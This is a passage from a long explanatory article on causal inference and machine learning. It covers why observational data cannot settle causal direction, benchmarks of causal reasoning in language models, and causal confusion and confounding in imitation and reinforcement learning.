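A lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of causation either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which half of all patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. The treatment may do nothing. Or a quarter of the patients may be people who would recover only if treated, but who never get the treatment. The records would be identical in both cases, but treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 50% in the first and 75% in the second.

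Observation does narrow the answer, however. On half of all evenings Ann's light is already on, so the visitor changes nothing. Ben's light is on in four fifths of those evenings, which contributes 0.4 to the probability. On the other half, switching Ann's light on might always lead to Ben's being on, or never, which adds between 0 and 0.5. So P(Y=1|do(X=1)) must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. A planner can sometimes manage with such a range, but the range may include both benefit and harm. In another invented example from the same work, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people develop. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

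### What breaks the tie

People do infer causes from observation, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem allows this when further assumptions support the inference. An experiment would need few assumptions in the porch example. The visitor could switch on Ann's light on 30 randomly chosen evenings. Ben's light should then be on for about 24 of those evenings if he copies her, and about 15 if he doesn't.

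Time order also helps. If Ann's light always comes on before Ben's, his light can't cause hers. But a message that reaches Ann before it reaches Ben could be causing both, so time order doesn't show that her light causes his.

The shape of the random variation can also reveal the direction of causation, if the analyst knows how the variation enters. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. An analyst sees only the pairs of numbers but assumes that the effect equals the cause plus independent noise. The difference Y − X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, which is consistent with X being the cause. But the difference depends on Y, since it must be 0 when Y is 1 and 1 when Y is 7, so Y can't be the cause. This method would fail if the relation were a straight line and both the cause and the noise followed a bell curve, because the data would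 fit both directions equally well.

A third variable may settle the matter too. Suppose Ann's and Ben's lights were uncorrelated, but each correlated with the light of a third neighbour, Carl. If Carl's light influenced both of theirs, or if influence ran from one to the other through Carl's, Ann's and Ben's lights would correlate. So Ann's and Ben's lights must each influence Carl's. This reasoning assumes no hidden causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that no two effects cancel exactly. Even then, it often determines the direction of only some of the arrows. The remaining possible graphs all imply the same independences and form a Markov equivalence class.

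All these methods use information that the records do not contain, so the question is where a network trained on records would get it.

### Why a bigger network does not help

A neural network trained on data from a causal model need not end up with that model inside it, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines neural causal models as structural causal models in which every rule is a neural network and the background variables are random numbers. For any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it exactly at all three levels of the ladder. But training on observational data ensures a match only at the lowest level, because the hierarchy theorem applies to neural causal models too.

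In the porch example, one neural causal model could have an arrow from Ann's light to Ben's, and another could have an arrow from Ben's to Ann's. The networks can represent the correct direction, but gradient descent cannot identify it from the data because both models can reach the lowest possible loss. Adding layers or more evenings of data does not change this.

To get around this, Xia and colleagues restrict the network to the arrows of a known causal graph, which has to come from outside the data. Their algorithm checks whether the graph and data together determine the effect of an intervention, and if so estimates it. If the graph has an arrow from Ann to Ben and no hidden common cause, the answer is 0.8. If it also allows a hidden common cause, the effect remains undetermined even though the arrow's direction is known.

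This result concerns what training on records can guarantee, so a network might still learn the right model by luck or because its design favours that model. The result also assumes that the data contain only observations of the variables, and the text that language models learn from may contain more.

### What text adds

A hospital database that lists who took a drug and who survived is observational. A journal article may report that doctors assigned the same drug at random and that it made no difference to survival. The article describes the result of an intervention, so a language model that learns to predict its text can also learn a fact about P(Y|do(X)). Training text also contains instructions, repair manuals, accident reports and arguments about what would have happened otherwise. The hierarchy theorem remains true, but it assumes purely observational data, and text like this does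 not meet that assumption.

Pearl accepted this in 2023. In an interview published in a magazine for statisticians (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*), he said of ChatGPT and GPT-4, "I have had to reconsider my proof" that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder no longer held because "text may contain information on levels two and three."

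Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why* (2018), which he had written with Mackenzie, a science journalist. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT's early replies missed the point, but after some prompting it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the second rifleman would have fired anyway, and Pearl graded that answer A+.

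Yet Pearl denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure in which to put new knowledge, and that a user who gave it a problem of the same form about inoculations would have to start prompting from scratch. This prediction was not tested in the interview. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that learns chess by playing discovers the effects of moves it has tried, but cannot use them to infer the effect of an untried move or of two actions combined.

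In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues made the stronger claim that large language models "cannot be causal". They explain the apparent successes with what they call a meta structural causal model, whose variables include causal facts about other causal models. An ordinary causal model might have a variable for whether a person smokes, while a meta model might have one for the fact that smoking causes cancer. People write such facts down, so they appear in text as correlations between words, which a language model can learn without modelling how smoke affects the lungs. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this happens whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly. They also found that the language models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

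So Pearl and his critics on this point agree that the causal knowledge comes from the text, but they disagree about how big a concession that is. As Pearl remarked, people also learn most of their causal knowledge from teachers and books, though he thinks they fit it into an innate causal template. Recited knowledge is often enough for planning. Someone who has only read that paracetamol lowers a fever can use the fact as well as someone who ran the trial. Recited knowledge fails in situations that nobody has described, and where the written claims are wrong.

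Experiments can help determine whether a model recites or reasons. A model that recites needs a source, so a good test describes relations that appear in no text, for example between invented words. If the model is reasoning, renaming the variables should not affect its accuracy, while deleting information that the answer depends on should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. A model could also pass by exploiting regularities in how people wrote the questions, much as the Waterbirds network exploited the background. To rule this out, researchers can check whether a simple program does equally well, and whether a model that does well on one test also does well on another that measures the same skill.

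### Two tests from 2023

The computer scientist Zhijing Jin and colleagues built the two best-known early tests. In one of them, Corr2Cause, the variables are only letters, so a model has almost nothing it can recite from its training text. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The model has to judge whether the claim follows, meaning that it is true in every causal graph consistent with the list. For example, a correlation between A and B is not enough to conclude that A causes B. But if A and B are independent and each correlates with C, it follows that A causes C, by the reasoning about Carl's light. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a collection of more than 200,000 such questions.

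*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) recounts that none of the 17 language models Jin and colleagues tested did satisfactorily. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29, against 20 for random guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's "valid" verdicts that are correct with the share of valid claims that it finds. Models trained on the questions themselves learned the style of the questions. One small model's score rose to 95 after training but fell to 55 when the questions were reworded, and a version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when the variables were renamed.

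Models trained to reason at length before answering can do well on Corr2Cause without being trained on it. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) instructed such models to follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that finds which variables are directly linked, identifies where two causes meet in a common effect, and works out the direction of whichever other links it can. The models then checked the claim against the result. With all the steps in one prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and OpenAI's o3-mini 66. Splitting the steps across four prompts raised the scores to 80 and 84, and o3-mini judged 95% of the claims correctly. The variables are only letters, so the models couldn't have produced these answers by reciting facts about the world. But they were given the method, so the result shows that they could carry out a causal inference, and doesn't show whether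 they would have found the method themselves.

CLadder, the other test, covers all three levels of the ladder. Each of its 10,112 questions describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no. Some questions are realistic, some contradict common sense, and some use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet". With a prompt that guided it through the steps, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of all the questions correctly in 2023, and 62.1% of those at the counterfactual level, where guessing would get about half right.

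*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) tested two open reasoning models on the full set. Qwen3 scored 84.2% overall and 71.5% on counterfactuals, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and 67.9%. When the two models debated the questions they disagreed on, their overall scores rose to 89.4% and 87.5%. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The models had to determine whether talent affects effort. DeepSeek-R1 first treated the correlation as an effect. It changed its answer after Qwen3 replied that selecting on admission creates the correlation, since less talented students need more effort to get in.

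### Shortcuts in CLadder

By 2026, reasoning models regularly scored above 90% on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined what those scores measure, using 9,866 newly generated questions of the same kind, and found that many questions about the average effect of a treatment have a shortcut. The text gives the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, so a model only has to compare the two numbers and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

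A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using surface features of the text. Four open language models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64% before training. After training on 2,000 questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%, regardless of size. CLadder has been public since 2023, so the leading models may well have been trained on similar questions.

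Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers took out some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But small changes could matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

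They conclude that the models probably exploit patterns they learned from CLadder data. There is strong evidence that a high CLadder score does not establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about what the models do instead. A person who had to answer yes or no without the graph would assume the most natural graph, and would often be right. A person can also do better than chance without numbers when asked whether smoking raises the risk of a disease.

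The results on a separate test are harder to interpret. On CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The models' success on CLadder evidently did not carry over. But if they had succeeded on CLadder by using the same shortcuts as the forest, those shortcuts should have worked on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the models rely on some other combination of features, which the result does not identify.

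*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder also doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies any causal conclusion, because it supplies the causal graph and the numbers. In practice, people often have to make that judgment before they can calculate anything.

### Causes and counterfactuals in ordinary text

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested causal reasoning about ordinary passages. They collected 4,145 passages and wrote three questions about each, with five possible answers. The first asks for a cause that the passage states or implies, which they call causal discovery. The second asks what a new action would lead to, and the third asks what would have happened if a past event had been different. For a passage about a heart attack, for example, the questions are what blocked the blood supply, what a procedure to reopen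 the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have limited the damage. To make it harder for models to answer from memory, the researchers kept only causes and effects that several strong models could not recognise as linked without the passage.

These are some of the scores without examples in the prompt, in per cent. Guessing would score 20%.

| | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
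|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| Humans | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On METER, the best models came close to people at finding stated causes but were about 18 points behind on counterfactuals. The two Qwen3 models scored almost the same on causal discovery, but the larger one did 18 points better on both of the harder levels. The version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering scored 70.6% on counterfactuals, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary version. A few worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 77.5%. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it. The newest models in the table date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

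Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes differed by level. When it failed to find a cause, it most often chose a statement that was true but irrelevant. On counterfactuals, half of its errors were answers with no basis in the passage. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to models relying on general knowledge instead of the text. In a further trial, pointing out the relevant sentences raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 4.6 points. These results partly fit the parrot thesis, since a model that only recited would fall back on what usually happens. But given how the researchers chose the passages, such a model would not get nearly three quarters of these questions right.

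Part of the drop from one level to the next may come from how the questions were made. The answers about causes came from existing human annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers at the other two levels and people then edited them. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), adds that multiple-choice questions may allow shortcuts and that METER's passages come largely from Wikipedia and news. It also notes that "intervention" in such tests means an action described in a story, which differs from manipulating the process that generates the data. METER therefore measures how well models follow causal descriptions, not whether they could resolve a tie like the one between Ann and Ben. The survey reports a relevant weakness in earlier GPT models, which tended to infer causal links where there were none. One possible reason is that people write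 that one event led to another far more often than they write that two events were unrelated.

### Open questions and study design

Real what-if questions seldom come with five options to choose from. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4 graded each answer by breaking it into causal links and checking whether the text supported them. It also scored the answer against a list of points specific to the question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3.

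These scores are not percentages of correct answers, since nobody knows what a world without smartphones would be like. Half of the score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, so a correct but terse answer could lose marks. The grader also comes from the same company as the top-ranked model, which is another reason for caution. The test does show that a fluent story about an alternative history can skip steps or revert to what happened in the real world.

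*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the problem the theorem raises, which is how to learn the effect of an intervention when it can't be determined from the data alone. It gave models the policy, setting and research aim from each of 744 published studies of real policies, such as tax reforms. The models had to design the study, including the variables, the method for separating the policy's effect from everything else, and the assumptions under which the conclusion would hold. One common method compares how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy, assuming that outcomes in both would have followed parallel trends if there had been no policy.

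GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same type of statistical model as the original researchers in 49.3% of cases. Splitting the work among cooperating copies of a model, each with its own role, improved scores by up to 25.1%. Economists can often study the same policy in several valid ways, so a departure from the published design isn't always an error. Still, choosing assumptions was clearly harder for these models than working with assumptions they were given.

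Newer models have done better on data-analysis tasks. On *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for data-science agents, GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4% in two sets of results, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. Its median error was also smaller: 0.084 compared with 0.223 in one set, and 0.155 compared with 0.437 in the other. Scores from even a few months earlier may therefore understate what current models can do.

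### Consistency and training

A model's accuracy alone may not show how it reaches its answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question three times: first as written, then with one premise changed, then with the change undone. A model that tracks the changes should return to its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. On school arithmetic problems, most of the small open models tested were more often correct than consistent, which suggests that they partly remembered the answers. On questions about short computer programs, they were generally more consistent than correct. The measure is imperfect because a model can see its first answer and repeat it.

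Training can improve causal reasoning, but good training data are scarce because experiments cost money and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, dealt with this by having language models write causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. To get the true answer to a counterfactual question, the researchers work out which background conditions fit the observed facts, change one variable and run the program with those conditions. The variables have meaningless four-letter names. For most types of question, the model in training must predict every observed variable, so it isn't rewarded for a lucky yes-or-no guess.

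Models trained on these programs got better at causal questions about medicine, which the training had not covered, and at tests that other researchers had built. They also outperformed larger models from the same family that had not received the training. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on causal questions also improved on several other tests, although one of these was CLadder, where a gain may reflect only shortcuts. The results of Astorga and colleagues are harder to explain as recitation, because training on nonsense words adds no medical facts to repeat. In their tests, however, the question includes the causal rules. The language model learns to work out what follows from a given causal model, but the problem of finding the right one remains unsolved.

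## What goes wrong when a predictor is used to act

In the tests so far, models answered questions. An agent must choose actions, and a simple way to build one, called behavioural cloning, is to train a network to predict what an expert would do and then carry out the prediction. The training data are recordings that pair what the expert could see with what the expert did next, and the network is trained like a classifier, with the action in place of the label. Problems start when the network takes over, because its actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect what it sees next.

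### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, because it has learned to brake only when the light is on. The same kind of network, trained with the dashboard covered, learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

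A rule that is useless for driving can still predict a recorded driver's braking accurately. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver stops for a pedestrian ten times and brakes for ten frames each time. The brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy. On the road, a network following this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes.

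Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the recordings show a light that turns on when the driver brakes. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light turns on, and the pedestrian is usually still there a moment later, so the driver brakes again. The light therefore correlates with the next braking action, although neither causes the other. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer correlates with pedestrians. A network that learned to brake in response to the light shows causal confusion, which means that it relies on something that correlates with the right action instead of on what causes that action.

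De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a simulated hopping robot (Hopper) and three Atari video games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. The networks without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the networks given the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

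Better prediction also went with worse driving in a more realistic setting. De Haan and colleagues cite a test by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where some networks received the car's recent path as well as the current view. These networks had a lower prediction error on recorded driving than networks without the path (0.83 against 0.99), but they scored lower for distance driven (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions.

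To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, let it try different subsets in the environment, and kept the one that earned the most reward. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates each input's contribution separately. On MountainCar and Hopper, it found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. The network had to act to find the causes in MountainCar. The PC algorithm could not have found them from recordings, because the current state follows so closely from the previous state and action that faithfulness fails.

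*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objected that this work confuses causality with distribution shift. It argued that the learner comes to rely on features that predict the expert's actions well but create strong feedback loops once the learner acts. The made-up recording partly supports this objection. A pedestrian is in view in every frame with braking and in no other, so the recording contains the right rule. Only 20 frames distinguish that rule from the wrong one, but a network that fitted those frames too, without memorising them, would ignore the light.

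### A model's own output as evidence

Another failure occurs when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so someone who watches the expert open box 1 can safely predict a prize. A model trained on such recordings learns that opened boxes contain prizes. When it has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

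Another example from the paper shows how the error builds up over two steps. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with 0.1. The model has learned these habits but does not know which arm is best on this machine, so it gives each arm a probability of 0.2. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

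Let θ be the best arm, a the pull and o the result. For someone watching the expert, the correct update is

P(θ|a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ, a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Arm 3 gets 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and each of the other four gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The total is 0.09, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the loss, because an expert would have had a reason to pull it. But the model had no such reason. Its pull is an intervention and contains no information about the machine, so the middle factor has to go:

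P(θ|do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ, a)

Arm 3 now gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and each of the other four arms gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The weights sum to 0.65, so the probability for arm 3 falls to 0.05/0.65 ≈ 0.08.

In the second step, the model predicts the expert's next pull and copies it. It pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.6b + 0.1(1 − b), where b is the probability that arm 3 is best. This is 0.27 with the wrong update and 0.14 with the right one, compared with 0.20 at the start. The wrong update therefore makes the model more likely to repeat a choice that has just failed. Under this update, each losing pull doubles the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, because the model multiplies those odds by 6 for its own choice and by 1/3 for the loss.

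Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each kind of update. Two of the runs with the wrong update settled on a bad arm, while all three with the right update were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

A bigger network or more recordings would not remove this bias. The expert made every pull in the recordings, so the first formula predicts them correctly, and better training brings the network closer to it. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training, ask the expert what they would have done in the same situation, and train the model on that answer. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. With recordings alone, training cannot continue once the model's action differs from the recorded one. It cannot switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because the best arm may have been different in that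 recording. Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from recordings alone an open problem and said it needs assumptions about the hidden causes.

The delusion matters less when the model can observe or infer what the expert knew. If the slot machine had a label naming the best arm, the model's own pulls would not affect its estimate of which arm is best.

Language models can make the same error because their own words enter the context along with the user's. Suppose a model writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In human text, such a sentence is evidence that the writer had seen the menu, so a pure predictor will continue as though cheeseburgers were available.

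*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in real language models, which make more errors on a long task when their own earlier errors are in the context. Showing the models only the most recent turns reduced the effect, and asking them to check their work did not fully remove it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this line of work found that the effect does not depend on model size and disappears when models reason before answering. The tasks were simple sums and look-ups with no hidden facts, so the earlier errors could be evidence only that the writer was careless. The results show that a model's own output can mislead it, but they don't directly test the theory of Ortega and colleagues.

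### What scale does

If a network's input includes the true cause of the expert's actions, larger models and more data might be enough for it to learn to rely on that cause. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing over 40 video games, including Doom, Quake and Minecraft. They then trained models with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters to predict the players' keyboard and mouse actions from the screen and the player's previous actions. At 20 frames a second, people mostly keep pressing the same keys from one frame to the next, so a model can predict the next action well by copying the last one.

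They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. Its inputs are whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The recorded driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, and obstacles last for several steps. They measured how causal the trained network was by

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light)

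Each network's score is the log of its probability of braking for an obstacle alone divided by its probability of braking for the light alone. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the score is log 90, or about 4.5. A network that relies on the light has a negative score, and a perfect driver's score is infinite. A network without hidden layers could have represented the causal rule, but it made no progress from a random start. Networks with hidden layers all came close to the rule, and deeper ones did so faster, so depth helped gradient descent find it.

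No such formula exists for a game like Quake, because nobody can list all the right reasons for an action. Yue and colleagues instead measured how much a model's predictions depend on the screen. They replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and calculated how far the predicted probabilities moved:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) )

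Here f is the model, o the original frames, õ the altered ones and a the past actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A model that only repeated the last action would score zero.

The score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, which ranged from 30 million to about 500 million frames, though the smallest dataset did not fit the pattern. It also rose throughout training, even after predictions on new recordings had started to get worse. Yue and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data may be a practical solution to causal confusion.

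The toy problem is good evidence for this because its measure separates the cause from the correlate. The large models' score shows only that they use the screen more, and a model that reacted to irrelevant scenery would also score well. Comparing the large models also can't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because the 600-million-parameter model had 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter model had 20.

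The models' performance in games gives some independent support. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored 37 (hits made minus hits taken), compared with 21 to 28 for the others. Blinded judges also preferred its play in commercial games, although the judges were the researchers. But in a hovercraft race, the largest model only tied with the 300-million-parameter model.

Other things besides scale also helped. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced copying of past actions when they had little data and when the model lacked a separate component for turning its decision into key presses. They also had people take over whenever a model got stuck, and added these corrections to the training data. The corrections made up less than 1% of the data, but they came from situations the model's own actions had produced.

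Recording where an expert looks can also reduce causal confusion, because it shows something about why the expert acted that the actions alone do not. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. Their training method penalises a network when its activity is concentrated on parts of the image that the person ignored. Its improvement over behavioural cloning was 179% larger than that of the next best method in the Atari games, and 76% larger in driving.

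### When the cause is hidden

Other recent experiments hide a cause from the learner on purpose. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner sees a compass instead, and the wind affects both the compass and the robot's movement. The learner might find that the expert turns right whenever the compass points east, when an eastward gust causes both. If the wind later changes, a learner that follows the compass walks into walls. In a second task, a simulated humanoid walks through a maze during earth tremors, with a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

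The researchers compared four ways of learning from an expert: behavioural cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. GAIL trains the learner until another network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded moves and 0 for its own. IQ-Learn infers from the recordings how valuable each action must have been to the expert. They ran each method once with all the available inputs and once with only those that a causal graph of the task marked as safe, which excluded the compass or vibration sensor. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the learners reached the goal under changed conditions, first with all inputs and then with the safe ones.

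| Maze | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0 → 77.9 | 0 → 74.1 | 0 → 90.7 | 0 → 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0 → 39.8 | 0 → 7.3 | 0 → 45.0 | 0 → 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 → 10.4 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 24.7 | 2.4 → 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 → 8.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 8.0 | 0 → 3.0 |

In the ant mazes, every method failed with all the inputs and improved without the compass. In the humanoid mazes, GAIL failed even with the safe inputs, and in the largest of these mazes the differences are too small to mean much. Both versions of each method performed about equally well when the wind and tremors matched the expert's recordings, so tests under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The adjustment also requires knowing the causal graph, which the researchers knew because they built the environments.

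Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that tries to work out which actions earn rewards from records of another player's actions and rewards. They used twelve Atari games and hid part of the screen from the learner but not from the player. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent. The player tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were. As an invented example, suppose that a centre shot scores 90% of the time when the opponent is in a corner and 10% otherwise, and that the opponent is in a corner half the time. If the player takes centre shots only when the opponent is in a corner, 90% of the centre shots in the records will score, but a player who cannot see the opponent will score with only 50%.

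Standard deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action. When it learned from these records, it lost almost every point in Pong, with an average score of −20.8. Li and colleagues changed the estimate to allow for hidden causes. Their method calculates the lowest value that the records allow for each action, like the 0.4 in the range of 0.4 to 0.9 that observation alone gave for the effect of switching on Ann's porch light. Where the player chose a different action from the one being evaluated, the method assumes the worst possible reward and next state. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Their method scored 21.0 in Pong. Across the twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the original player scores 1, it averaged 1.04, compared with 0.10 for the standard method.

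### Why more data helps in one case and not the other

These failures are consistent with the results on scale. In the brake-light recording, the network's input includes both the pedestrian and the light. The ideal prediction is to brake if there is a pedestrian and not otherwise, whatever the light shows. More data and greater capability therefore make the network more likely to learn this rule.

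Now suppose that dirt on the lens hides the pedestrians from the camera but not from the driver. The best prediction then has to use the light. Of the 100 frames with the light on, the driver brakes in 90, and of the 900 with it off, in 10:

P(brake | light on) = 0.9

P(brake | light off) = 0.011

A network that acts by drawing from these probabilities will brake 10% of the time, in bursts that average ten frames, just as the driver did. But it will brake at random times, whether or not anyone is crossing the road. A thousand times more footage would only make the two probabilities more precise.

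Researchers on both sides of the terminology dispute accept this distinction. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes the original brake-light failure to feedback, but agrees that unobserved confounders would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden confounders as a separate problem from causal confusion. In its simulated recommendation system, imitation was optimal while the hidden conditions stayed the same, and got worse as they changed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts both problems in one framework, where a road hazard can be the hidden confounder that affects both the braking and the light.

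The players whom Yue and colleagues recorded saw the same screen as the models, so most of the reasons for their actions were visible. Tagor and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, removed some of these reasons from their models' input. Li and colleagues write that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance", but this follows from the theory, as their experiments did not vary the size of the network. Scale may still help where a hidden cause leaves traces in the context, as in the two-town example.

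A badly chosen input can do harm that more data does not fix, even when every cause is visible. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept a large robot model fixed and trained a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator took over. The small network's target was the human's action minus the large model's action. If the large model's action is also an input, the small network can copy it with the sign reversed, which cancels the large model out. The small network then has to learn the human's whole action from a few examples. Guo and colleagues proved that, with this input, learning the correction is the same problem as learning the whole action, however much data there is. When they removed the input, two hours of human data raised a robot's success at plugging in a connector from 10.0% to 53.3%. They describe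 causal confusion as a persistent problem in imitation learning, since researchers have so far needed a different fix for each form of it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The reinforcement learning that often follows imitation changes the kind of data a system learns from, because the system's own actions now produce them. In another player's records, a hidden cause U may influence both the action X and the outcome Y. When the system chooses X using only its own observations S, U can no longer influence the choice except through S. The outcomes it records then satisfy

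P(Y|X=x, S=s) = P(Y|do(X=x), S=s)

so its experience is interventional data. A Pong player who tries centre shots without seeing the opponent will find that they succeed half the time in the invented example, and not nine times in ten. A car that never brakes will crash in the simulator and lose reward, however well its rule fitted the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues needed only tens of attempts to correct the confused networks on MountainCar and Hopper, because the networks had already learned the candidate rules from demonstrations and the attempts were needed only to choose between them. Learning from scratch took much longer. A standard network that Li and colleagues let play the masked games for itself had learned little after a million steps, but it usually began to improve after about three million. This suggests why pretraining and reinforcement learning work well together. Pretraining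 can supply the right rule along with several wrong ones, and acting can then show which one is right.

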